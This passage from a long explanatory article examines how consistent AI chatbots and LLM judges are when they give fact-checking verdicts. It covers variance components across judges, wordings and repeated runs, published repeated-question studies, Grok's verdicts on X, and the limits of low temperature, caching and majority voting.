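Messing's study applies these methods to systems in which one model answers and others score the answers. Its safety test used 141 answers that four models gave to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded the study. Three judge models classified each answer as safe or unsafe under five versions of the instructions and several temperatures, with eight repetitions.

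Differences in the judges' overall leniency (level noise) accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers (pattern noise) for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5 percent by itself, but its effect on particular judges added 12.4 percent. Across the study's applications, the choice of judge usually mattered most, while temperature and repetition mattered much less.

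The percentages describe the uncertainty in the overall average, for which the calculation divides run noise by the total number of judgments, so a small share for run noise doesn't mean that repeated judgments hardly varied. For individual answers, run noise was one of the larger components, ranging from 0.001 for questions seeking specialised advice to 0.033 for those about sex crimes. These values are equivalent to disagreement rates of 0.2 and 6.6 percent. An auditor should therefore check whether a published share refers to one verdict or to an average over thousands.

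The distinction also affects the margin of error for a headline figure such as "the model calls 57 percent of claims true". In the 200-claim example, calculating from ten runs of one wording gives a standard error of √(0.186 / 200), or 3.0 percentage points. This leaves out the variance from the wording's general leaning, 0.005, which raises the standard error to 7.7 points. With 2,000 claims, the first calculation gives 1.0 point, but the real standard error is still 7.1 because extra claims don't cancel out a leaning that affects all of them. Running five wordings twice each on the original 200 claims lowers the standard error to 4.3 points.

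Messing found the same effect with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. When a single judge and prompt scored 100 comparisons, the usual 95 percent interval had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 comparisons it contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time. For the safety test, using three prompts and three judges without repetition would halve the standard error at nine times the cost of a single judgment per answer. Using the full set of combinations would reduce it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost.

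When an audit compares models, the models take the place of the claims. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to up to 42 combinations of model and prompt. Adding questions cannot remove the effect of a judge favouring certain models, just as adding runs cannot remove the effect of a wording. With one judge, the relative coefficient on MT-Bench could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the benchmark had. Asking judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised this limit to 0.99, but an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second.

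For factual verdicts, the equivalent of Messing's judge is the grader that sorts answers into categories. Its influence is probably smaller when the answers are plainly "true" or "false" than when they are hedged. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found large differences between tasks when models from several providers scored the same texts. Real differences between the texts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in scores for sentiment, but only 13 percent for integrity and 4 percent for how specific the language was. Because figures from another task may be far off, an auditor who wants to know the grader's share has to include a second grader in the pilot.

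### Perfect agreement between runs

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a pilot in which a model judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each response the same score both times. This made the reliability coefficient 1.000, regardless of how good or bad the judge was.

Repeated runs sometimes agree only because a stored reply was returned instead of a new one. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models was storing replies, and at first 99.8 percent of the repeated judgments were exact copies of earlier ones, which made the run component appear to be zero. Anand noticed because the study's logs included an identifier for each response.

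If the repetition is real and the verdicts still never change, varying the wording can provide information that repetition can't. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models without random sampling and found that rewording alone could change their answers. Zhu simulated a judge that is perfectly consistent within each wording but leans differently in each. With 210 responses and three wordings, the analysis recovered the variance due to wording correctly on average, and the absolute coefficient averaged 0.865. But three wordings are too few for a single study, because the coefficient ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 across the middle 90 percent of simulated studies.

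Varying the wording and the model won't reveal a bias that all the models share under every wording. In Kishore's invented data, all three models gave longer answers higher scores than the human raters did, whatever the prompt, so the analysis counted part of this bias as real differences between the answers. Only a separate check against the human ratings revealed it.

### How the choice of cases affects the result

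Like kappa, these coefficients can change even when the noise doesn't, because they also depend on how much the cases differ. If the 200 claims had a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.16, with the same noise, the relative coefficient for one call would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72 percent scored between 0.01 and 0.68 on one common measure of reliability, depending only on how widely the responses varied in quality.

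Żatuchin's brand-recommendation audit contains a real example. For 250 different questions, each asked five times of three models, the coefficient for a five-run average was 0.96. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, asked of Gemini alone, it was 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The variance between runs was almost the same, at 0.080 for the 250 questions and 0.082 for the gift question. But the variance between the 250 questions was 0.414, while the variance between the five versions was only 0.006. The gift question's coefficient was therefore low mostly because its versions differed so little from one another, not because its answers were less steady. In an audit of rewordings, such a small difference would be a good result.

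A single unusual language or model can also account for most of a variance component. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands, collected in eight languages from three providers. A program scored the sentiment of each answer, and language accounted for 26 percent of the variance in the scores. When Żatuchin left out the English answers, the share fell to 5 percent. Leaving out any one of the other languages instead gave a share between 26.8 and 28.0 percent.

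English supplied 591 of the 668 negative scores but only about an eighth of the answers. The English answers may actually have been more negative, or the scoring program may have treated English text differently. The program was trained to score sentiment on tweets, and of the eight languages, only English was in its training set. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. More than nine tenths of the scores were exactly zero, so the linear model is a rough approximation.

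The 26 and 5 percent are shares of different totals, so the difference between them does not mean that English caused 21 percent of the variance. Without English, the total variance was 65 percent smaller, so the share due to brand rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent even though the variance due to brand nearly halved. The audit should therefore report the variances as well as the percentages.

A study should also repeat the analysis, leaving out each language, wording or model version in turn. Suppose a model calls 60 percent of claims true in English, Spanish and Hindi but only 20 percent in Persian. The variance between the four language averages is 0.04, and without Persian it is zero. Reporting a general "language effect" would hide that the whole difference is between Persian and the other three.

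## What repeated-question studies have found

Few published audits split the variation in a model's answers into its sources. Most report the share of questions that the model answered consistently, and researchers don't agree on what "consistently" means. A reader can still compare the audits' figures after some arithmetic.

### Repeating the same question

Cicek and colleagues put 719 business hypotheses to ChatGPT ten times each and reported consistent answers about 73 percent of the time. If "consistent" is defined by the strictest rule, ten identical verdicts, two quite different patterns would produce that figure. In the first, the model gives its usual verdict with probability 0.97 on every hypothesis, and two runs disagree 6 percent of the time. In the second, the model never varies on 72 percent of the hypotheses and gives its usual verdict with probability 0.7 on the rest, and two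 runs disagree 12 percent of the time on average. The even splits that Cicek described suggest something closer to the second pattern.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, used a looser rule. These IBM researchers ran open models ten times on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and called a question consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically managed this on 50 to 80 percent of questions at low temperatures. Models about ten times larger did much better:

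| Model | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

The instruction-trained versions of IBM's own 8-billion-parameter Granite models scored much like Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of them has the same published figures in every column as a 2-billion-parameter version, probably because of a copying error.

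Pinhanez and colleagues treat nine matches in ten as equivalent to 99 percent reliability, which is too generous. A question on which the model gives its usual answer with probability 0.9 will pass this test 74 percent of the time, and one with probability 0.8 will pass 38 percent of the time. Most runs stopped after three tokens, so the models had to answer almost immediately, and the results don't carry over to models that reason before answering.

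The study's most useful lesson for auditors is that a stable benchmark score is no evidence that individual answers are stable. At temperature 1.0, Llama 3 8B Instruct was inconsistent on half of the questions, yet its ten test scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points around an average of 61.6 percent. Between runs, the number of answers that changed from right to wrong nearly equalled the number that changed from wrong to right.

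In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on whether a model's judgment of its own output agrees with what it had set out to write. As a check, they reran 200 of the tests five times with identical prompts and settings. On average, 92.3 percent of the runs matched the most common outcome, which they call highly stable.

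With five runs and two possible outcomes, the share of runs that match the most common outcome can only be 100, 80 or 60 percent for any single test. An average of 92.3 percent therefore means that between 19 and 39 percent of the tests changed outcome at least once, and that two runs of the same test disagreed 12 to 15 percent of the time. The figure pools all ten models, so it doesn't show whether the newer ones were steadier.

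### Whether stronger models are steadier

The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google team tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. More than half of the prompts include an image. Each model answered every prompt six times at its provider's default sampling settings, without search or other tools, and a Gemini model marked the answers right or wrong.

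From the six runs, Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of four runs is right and the chance that all four are. For GPT-6.2 Astra these are 97.9 and 97.5 percent. The difference, 0.4 points, is the chance that four runs will include both a right answer and a wrong one. The same subtraction gives these chances for four pairs of older and newer models, at two levels of reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers):

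| Model | Mixed results in four runs, highest effort tested | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.2% | 16.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.1% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.2% | 16.6% |

At the highest effort, the newer model is steadier in every pair, but at low effort the two newer OpenAI models are less steady than their predecessors. They also reasoned much less at that setting. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 14 reasoning tokens per answer and GPT-6 Astra 65. So a claim that a new model is steadier than an old one means little without the effort setting, and an audit at high effort may overstate how steady a product is when it runs at low effort.

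Cheaper models generally gave mixed results more often. Even at their highest effort, GPT-6 Luna had about a 25 percent chance of mixed results and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite about 31 percent. The pattern was less regular among the strongest models. Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon gave mixed results slightly less often than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon (2.3 percent against 3.2 percent), but the difference was about five prompts.

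These rates are probably much higher than they would be on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. Most of the comparison between generations is still valid, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. Marking answers as right or wrong also hides some disagreement between runs. If a model counts five mugs in one run and six in the next, and the correct number is four, both answers are marked wrong.

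Few of the prompts resemble the claims people send to a fact-checker. Only three of the 136 prompt groups test whether a model recognises that something did not happen or does not exist. The results support a general trend towards steadier answers, but an auditor can't use them to predict the disagreement rate on a particular topic, such as vaccines.

### Errors that repeat

When a model's answers rarely vary, most of its errors are ones it makes every time. At temperature 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was inconsistent on only 2 percent of the questions in the IBM study but consistently wrong on 18 percent. Asking it each question ten times would have flagged very few of its mistakes.

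Consistency was a better sign of correctness in the smaller model. At temperature 1.0, Llama 3 8B Instruct was right on 86 percent of the questions it answered consistently, compared with 62 percent overall. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 83 and 80.5 percent. Agreement between runs is therefore likely to become a weaker sign of correctness as models improve, at least when they answer without reasoning.

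The results of Kelly and colleagues allow a similar calculation. If one run fails, the chance that three more runs on the same prompt would also fail is the rate at which all four runs fail divided by the rate at which a single run fails. For GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, this is 2.1 / 2.24, or about 94 percent. For the other seven models in the table above, it ranges from 56 to 71 percent, with no clear difference between older and newer versions. A user who doubts a wrong answer from one of those seven has a fair chance of seeing a right one by asking three more times, but asking GPT-6.2 Astra again would hardly ever help.

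Mancoridis and Hitzig make the stronger claim that more consistent models are more prone to mistakes. They measure whether a model's judgments agree with what it wrote, rather than whether it repeats a verdict. In each of their twelve tests, a model writes something that should meet a criterion and then judges whether it does. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line of a football pitch, listed its attributes, and then denied that the line had all of them. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the ten models, the average was 0.89 when a model wrote a valid example of a concept and then judged it. The average was −0.08 when a model deliberately gave an incomplete reason for a correct answer and then judged that reason.

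Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency score with how often it reproduced clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher consistency made more of these errors, even after allowing for their medical knowledge. An increase of 0.1 in the consistency score was associated with about 12 percent higher odds of an error. But the comparison covered only ten models, and the association disappeared within each model, so a model was no more error-prone on the concepts it handled most consistently. The researchers also note that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it is shown would score high for consistency on many of these tests, and would probably miss clinical errors too.

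The study is therefore weak evidence that making verdicts more stable would make them less accurate, but better evidence that a buyer can't assume the more consistent of two models will make fewer mistakes.

### Where the conflicts concentrate

A minority of questions causes most of the disagreement between a model's answers, although an average disagreement rate can suggest that the model wavers a little on everything. Kelly and colleagues wrote their prompts in families of four, with a first prompt and three variants that change names, order or visual layout but keep the same kind of task. Among the twelve best models, between 61 and 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, and the model solved the other three in all six runs.

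Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three variants together had only 11 failures. The researchers had checked this family by hand for ambiguity. Something specific to the prompt must have caused the failures, but it is hard to say what without examining it closely.

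Images are a frequent cause of variation. Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73 percent of them to errors in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. The nine best models got all 16 runs right, four on each of four variants, in 83 to 97 percent of the text-only question families and 64 to 89 percent of the families with images. Many factual claims come with a picture or video, so an audit that mixes text claims with image claims should report the two separately.

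Conflict between verdicts on claims also clusters at the boundary between definite and qualified answers. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) had two people sort the same 100 Grok replies into true, false, mixed and declined. The two readers agreed on 84 replies. When both chose either true or false, they agreed 99 percent of the time. Almost all their disagreement was over whether Grok had given a definite verdict. Some of the apparent conflict between two replies will therefore come from how readers sort them.

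### Wording and repetition

With a strong model, small changes to a question can reveal more variation than repetition does. If GPT-6.2 Astra answers one prompt in *Humanity's First Exam* four times, the chance of a mixed result is 0.4 percent. If it answers all four prompts in a family once each, the chance is roughly 7 percent. The second number is an estimate based on two published figures. The model failed at least once in 16 runs on 7.6 percent of families, and nearly all its failures were on prompts it failed every time, so one pass through a family would reveal most of them.

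The variants in this comparison can have different correct answers, so a model that counts four mugs correctly in one picture and miscounts the mugs in another has not contradicted itself. The 7 percent therefore measures uneven ability on similar questions, which is broader than sensitivity to wording. Kelly and colleagues found that the original prompts and their variants were about equally difficult, so there is no sign that models had simply learned the original phrasing.

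Studies that change only the words around a question are closer to what an auditor needs. In *Beyond Verdicts*, the share of false claims that GPT-5 caught changed by 42 percentage points when it was given detailed instructions, more than repetition alone changed results in any of the studies of capable models. The rewordings that Matta and colleagues tested had a smaller effect, part of which was probably sampling error.

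There are exceptions. In Żatuchin's test of the question about Valentine's gifts, repeating the question changed the answers far more than rewording it did, perhaps because a request for gift ideas has many acceptable answers. The small models in the IBM study also varied so much between identical runs that an auditor would have to repeat each wording several times before attributing any difference to the wording.

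The evidence favours spending most of an audit's queries on different wordings when the model is strong and the questions have definite answers. Evidence on factual claims in particular is still limited. Kelly and colleagues know of no earlier benchmark that measured repetition and variants together on elementary tasks, and their own set contains few claims of the kind people ask a chatbot to check.

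### The same questions on different days

The benchmark closest to ordinary fact-checking is Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. There were five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026). People scored the answers on five criteria, including consistency, defined as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is asked in a different way.

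Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether, so outright reversals seem to have been uncommon on settled civic questions. More often the chatbots presented old information as current or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and a chatbot can repeat either mistake identically every day.

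Ten weeks of daily answers are enough to catch fairly rare reversals, provided someone reads every answer. If a model gives the opposite verdict in 5 percent of runs, 70 daily answers have a 97 percent chance of including at least one reversal. At 1 percent, the chance is about 50 percent.

An audit this long may also span an update, which can make a single change of answer look like frequent switching. If a chatbot answers "no" for 35 days and "yes" for the next 35, its answers differ in 51 percent of all pairs of days, about the same as for a chatbot that answers at random. Comparing consecutive days distinguishes the two, because the first chatbot's answer changes once in 69 comparisons, while the random one's changes about half the time.

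Full Fact's separate trial of false claims is less informative about repetition because reporters asked about each claim at only two points, before and after publishing the fact check. The charity counted 39 major errors in five months, 33 before an article appeared and 6 afterwards. Five of those six were errors that a model had already made and did not correct.

### Repeated and conflicting verdicts on X

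Many X users ask Grok about the same post, which creates a much larger natural experiment. Wack and Warren took a 10 percent sample of requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 queries. They used a Claude model to sort Grok's replies. In their main sample, Grok gave 23,572 verdicts of true or false on 19,042 posts.

Wack and Warren studied how often people doubt true information, but their totals also give a partial measure of how often Grok contradicts itself. Leaving out the posts with conflicting answers reduces the number from 19,042 to 18,809, so 233 posts, or 1.2 percent, received both verdicts. This low rate is weak evidence of consistency, because most posts appear in the sample only once and could not show a conflict.

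It is more useful to calculate the share of conflicts among posts with at least two verdicts. Wack and Warren do not report how many such posts there were, but there can't be more than 23,572 − 19,042 = 4,530, because each needs at least one extra verdict. So at least 233 / 4,530, or 5.1 percent, of them had conflicting verdicts. The verdicts were evenly split on 144 of the 233 posts.

Some of these conflicts may be mistakes by the Claude model that sorted the replies. When the model and a human coder both found a verdict of true or false in a reply, they disagreed about which it was 3 to 5 percent of the time. If the model misclassifies 3 percent of replies at random, then 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8 percent, of posts with two identical verdicts will appear to have a conflict, which is as large as the minimum rate. Other conflicts may have arisen because new evidence arrived between two replies.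 Someone would have to read the 233 sets of replies to find out how many contain real contradictions.

Even so, Grok's answers about most posts probably contradict each other less often than its answers about the airport video did. That video was part of a breaking story, with little reliable information in the first hours.

Wack and Warren also compared Grok with another system. They had Perplexity's search model judge 600 of the queried posts, 200 for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts. Where Perplexity reached a definite conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8 percent of its false ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 across those 355 posts. Counting the posts Perplexity could not settle as disagreements lowers the percentages to 74.5 and 71. Perplexity also reached a definite conclusion on 167 of the posts Grok had rated mixed, and found the claim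 accurate in 100 and inaccurate in 67. A user who got a qualified answer from Grok could therefore have got a firm true or false from Perplexity.

These percentages don't measure how often Grok would give the same verdict again if asked the same question. Grok and Perplexity could disagree on a fifth of posts even if each always repeated its own verdict on a given post.

Full Fact's list of errors shows the same kind of difference between products. In 16 of the 33 cases before publication, only one of the five models tested made the listed error, and there was no case in which all five made it. Someone who checked the claim with a second chatbot would often have noticed a conflict, although the second chatbot might have been the wrong one.

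### Professional fact-checkers as a comparison

Fact-checkers also disagree with one another. Wack and Warren report a study by Renault and colleagues, who counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Renault's team hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts as true, false or uncertain. On average, two of the fact-checkers gave the same rating 59.3 percent of the time, and Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time.

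This comparison is fair in one important respect, because nobody combined the fact-checkers' ratings beforehand. The 1.4-point difference is well within the margin of error for 188 posts. By this measure, Grok-3 was about as close to a professional as another professional would have been.

Neither level of agreement is high. If the three ratings were equally common, two raters would agree a third of the time by chance, and the fact-checkers' 59.3 percent would correspond to a kappa of about 0.39. The posts were probably harder to judge than average, since users had doubted them. Some of the disagreement may also be over when to choose "uncertain", as it was for the people who sorted Grok's replies. Agreement between Grok and Perplexity in the later study is much higher, at around 82 percent, partly because that figure leaves out uncertain and mixed verdicts. Comparing it with the fact-checkers'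 59.3 percent would make the chatbots seem far more consistent than the professionals without good reason.

On simpler tasks, people can be less reliable than the best models. Kelly and colleagues gave the first prompt in each family to four people, who could not use a calculator or search the web, and kept only the families where at least three of them succeeded. Even on those prompts, people were right 90.8 percent of the time. All four succeeded on 86 of the 136 prompts, and three succeeded on the other 50. For two of the four people chosen at random, one would be right and the other wrong on 18 percent of the prompts. People were better at reading images and worse at logic and arithmetic. On one prompt the researchers tried, three of four people fell for a false premise, naming a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

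All these human figures measure disagreement between different people. The closest chatbot equivalent is the disagreement between Grok and Perplexity, or between two models in Full Fact's trial. A human equivalent of repeated runs would require the same fact-checker to judge the same claim twice on the same evidence.

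## Reducing the variation without freezing in errors

A company whose chatbot has a disagreement rate of 10 percent could cut the rate to zero in a day by saving one answer to each claim and showing it to everyone who asks, but the chatbot would be wrong about as often as before. The error rate on a claim is the sum of a bias term and a noise term, and several popular remedies reduce the noise partly by increasing the bias. An auditor therefore needs to know how each remedy affects both terms and what it costs.

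### Lower temperatures and stored answers

Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation and makes the more likely verdict even more likely. In the earlier example of a one-word answer, lowering it from 1 to 0.2 raises the probability of "true" from 0.60 to 0.88. Two users then disagree 21 percent of the time instead of 48 percent. If the claim is true, the error rate falls from 40 to 12 percent, but if it is false, the error rate rises from 60 to 88 percent.

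When Pinhanez and colleagues lowered the temperature of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 1.0 to 0.3, the share of questions it consistently got right rose from 43 to 58 percent, and the share it consistently got wrong rose from 7 to 22 percent. About half of the increase in consistency therefore came from wrong answers, and average accuracy improved by only 3 percentage points.

If a model reasons before answering, temperature zero may not even return its most frequent verdict. In the earlier example with two kinds of reasoning trace, suppose that 49 percent of traces open in a way that leads to "true" 95 percent of the time, and the other 51 percent open in a way that leads to "true" 25 percent of the time. Over many sampled runs, the model answers "true" 59 percent of the time. At temperature zero, it follows the slightly more likely opening, so it will probably answer "false" to everyone.

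A stored answer keeps whatever verdict the first run gave. Suppose a model judges each of 1,000 true claims correctly with probability p = 0.7. Without storage, about 30 percent of the people who ask about any given claim get a wrong answer. With storage, everyone who asks gets the wrong answer on about 300 claims and the right answer on the other 700. The overall error rate is still 30 percent, but a user who doubts a wrong answer can no longer check it by asking again. Deterministic serving has much the same drawback when the question is worded the same way each time.

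Storing answers lets someone check them. A fact-checker could review the stored replies to the hundred most common claims, and each correction would reach every later user. Storage also saves computation. The answers need an expiry date, though, because a reply saved in the first hour of a news story may be wrong by the evening.

### Voting over several runs

Instead of keeping one draw, a system can run the model several times and return the majority verdict. Suppose 70 percent of runs are right about a claim. A vote of five is right when at least three runs are right:

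- all five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

If 70 percent of runs are right, a majority vote of five runs is right with probability 0.84. Two users who each take their own vote of five will disagree with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.27, compared with 0.42 for single runs. If only 30 percent of runs are right, voting raises the error rate from 70 to 84 percent.

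| Share of runs that are right | Error: one run | Error: vote of 5 | Error: vote of 15 | Disagreement: one run | Disagreement: vote of 5 | Disagreement: vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16% | 5% | 42% | 27% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 32% | 21% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 68% | 79% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 84% | 95% | 42% | 27% | 10% |

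Disagreement is the same at 0.3 and 0.7, so a team that tracks only disagreement will see the same improvement whether voting is correcting the model or making it wrong more often.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in a 2023 paper. The method samples several chains of reasoning for one problem and keeps the most common final answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes the logic: an unsure model will produce different answers, so agreement is evidence that an answer is correct.

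That logic works better for problems with many possible answers than for fact-checking. Suppose a model is right in 40 percent of runs. On an arithmetic problem, the wrong answers might be spread over six other numbers, with 10 percent each, so a vote over many runs will return the right number. On a true-or-false claim, the other 60 percent of runs all give the same wrong verdict, so the vote will return that verdict.

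Voting can lower accuracy on most questions while raising the average score. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer each of 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions 64 times. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose from 34.2 percent with one answer to 36.9 percent with a vote of 64, but the chance of a right answer fell on 56.6 percent of the questions. For Llama 3 8B, that chance fell on 65.7 percent of them. The average rose because accuracy improved greatly on a few questions, by as much as 70 points. These models scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so voting should harm a much smaller share of ordinary claims.

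In Bahuguna's test, agreement between runs did not identify the questions where voting would make results worse. The rule drew eight answers, accepted the most common one if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8 percent, practically the same as with always voting over 64, and the rule used only about 40 answers per question. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 53 percent of the time for Qwen and 29 percent for Llama.

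Larger models can have the same problem on hard questions. Althoubi cites Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit of 265,000 answers. In that audit, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of the science questions where more than 80 percent of its answers agreed. GPT-4.1 is old by now, and the students who ran the tests did not record its exact version.

### Shared errors

Repeated runs on one claim are independent, but they all have the same probability of being right, which limits how much voting can improve accuracy across a set of claims. Suppose 90 percent of runs are right on four fifths of the claims, and 20 percent are right on the remaining fifth. Single runs are then right 76 percent of the time. A majority vote of five is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent if every claim had the same 76 percent chance, because voting lowers accuracy on the difficult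 fifth. Voting reduces disagreement between repeated answers on the same claim from 21 to 4 percent, but it reduces the error rate only from 24 to 20 percent.

More votes won't reduce that 20 percent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of votes grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which a single vote is more likely wrong than right.

A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

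effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. In the example of easy and difficult claims, the correlation is 0.43, so five votes are worth about 1.8. The paper also tested giving each attempt at competition mathematics a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but this did not solve the problem.

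Combining votes from different companies' models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single model on 71.8 percent. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

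Comparing the panel with the best model is a little harsh, since nobody knows which model is best without an answer key. Kohli's error rates imply that the average model was right on 67.5 percent of items, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a model chosen at random. But anyone who has a set of claims with known answers can identify the best model and avoid paying for the other eight. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, against 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but on average 87 percent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

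According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), combining models improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. An auditor also has to avoid counting correlated votes as separate evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared pairs of AI systems using panels of model judges. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better when each vote was treated as an independent observation, but not when the analysis accounted for several votes being on the same item.

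Reasoning has two opposite effects on voting. Althoubi ran two Qwen models with reasoning on and off, keeping everything else the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test.

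### Larger models, more votes or more roles

A fact-checking system with spare computing power could use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, every method received the same mixture of relevant evidence and passages written for other claims, and none could search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

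In the system with several roles, called a Tribunal, two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the passages. An auditor model then reads the quotations without knowing which side proposed them. A fixed rule turns the findings the auditor accepts into a verdict, or into an abstention if it accepts none.

| Method | Correct out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
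|---|---|---|
| One reading, 9-billion-parameter model | 186 | 3,754 |
| One reading, 27-billion-parameter model | 156 | 3,824 |
| Vote of five readings, smaller model | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone, smaller model | 164 | 17,244 |
| One reading, replaced whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

The vote corrected 17 of the single reading's wrong verdicts and changed 7 correct ones to wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 6.7, but the vote used five times as many tokens. Combining the single reading with the Tribunal gave about the same gain for slightly more tokens. The Tribunal also produces a record of quotations that a person can inspect, although a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim.

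All the readings used temperature zero, and the five in each vote differed only in the order of the passages. All five agreed on 200 claims, so reordering the passages changed at least one verdict on the remaining third.

The larger model did worse mainly because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model. According to one claim, two named men had received eight-month prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but left out the names. The smaller model called the claim supported, as the fact-checkers had, while the larger one answered "not enough information" because the names were missing. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the instructions with the smaller model, so the result is poor evidence that small models are better fact-checkers, but it does show that a larger model can introduce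 its own bias.

The study also measured how much the models' errors overlapped, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than their accuracy would predict and 1 means that they failed on exactly the same claims. The larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.78. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen models scored only 0.52, despite coming from the same developer. Someone choosing a second model to check the first should therefore measure the overlap on claims with known answers instead of relying on who developed the models.

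### Splitting the judgment into parts

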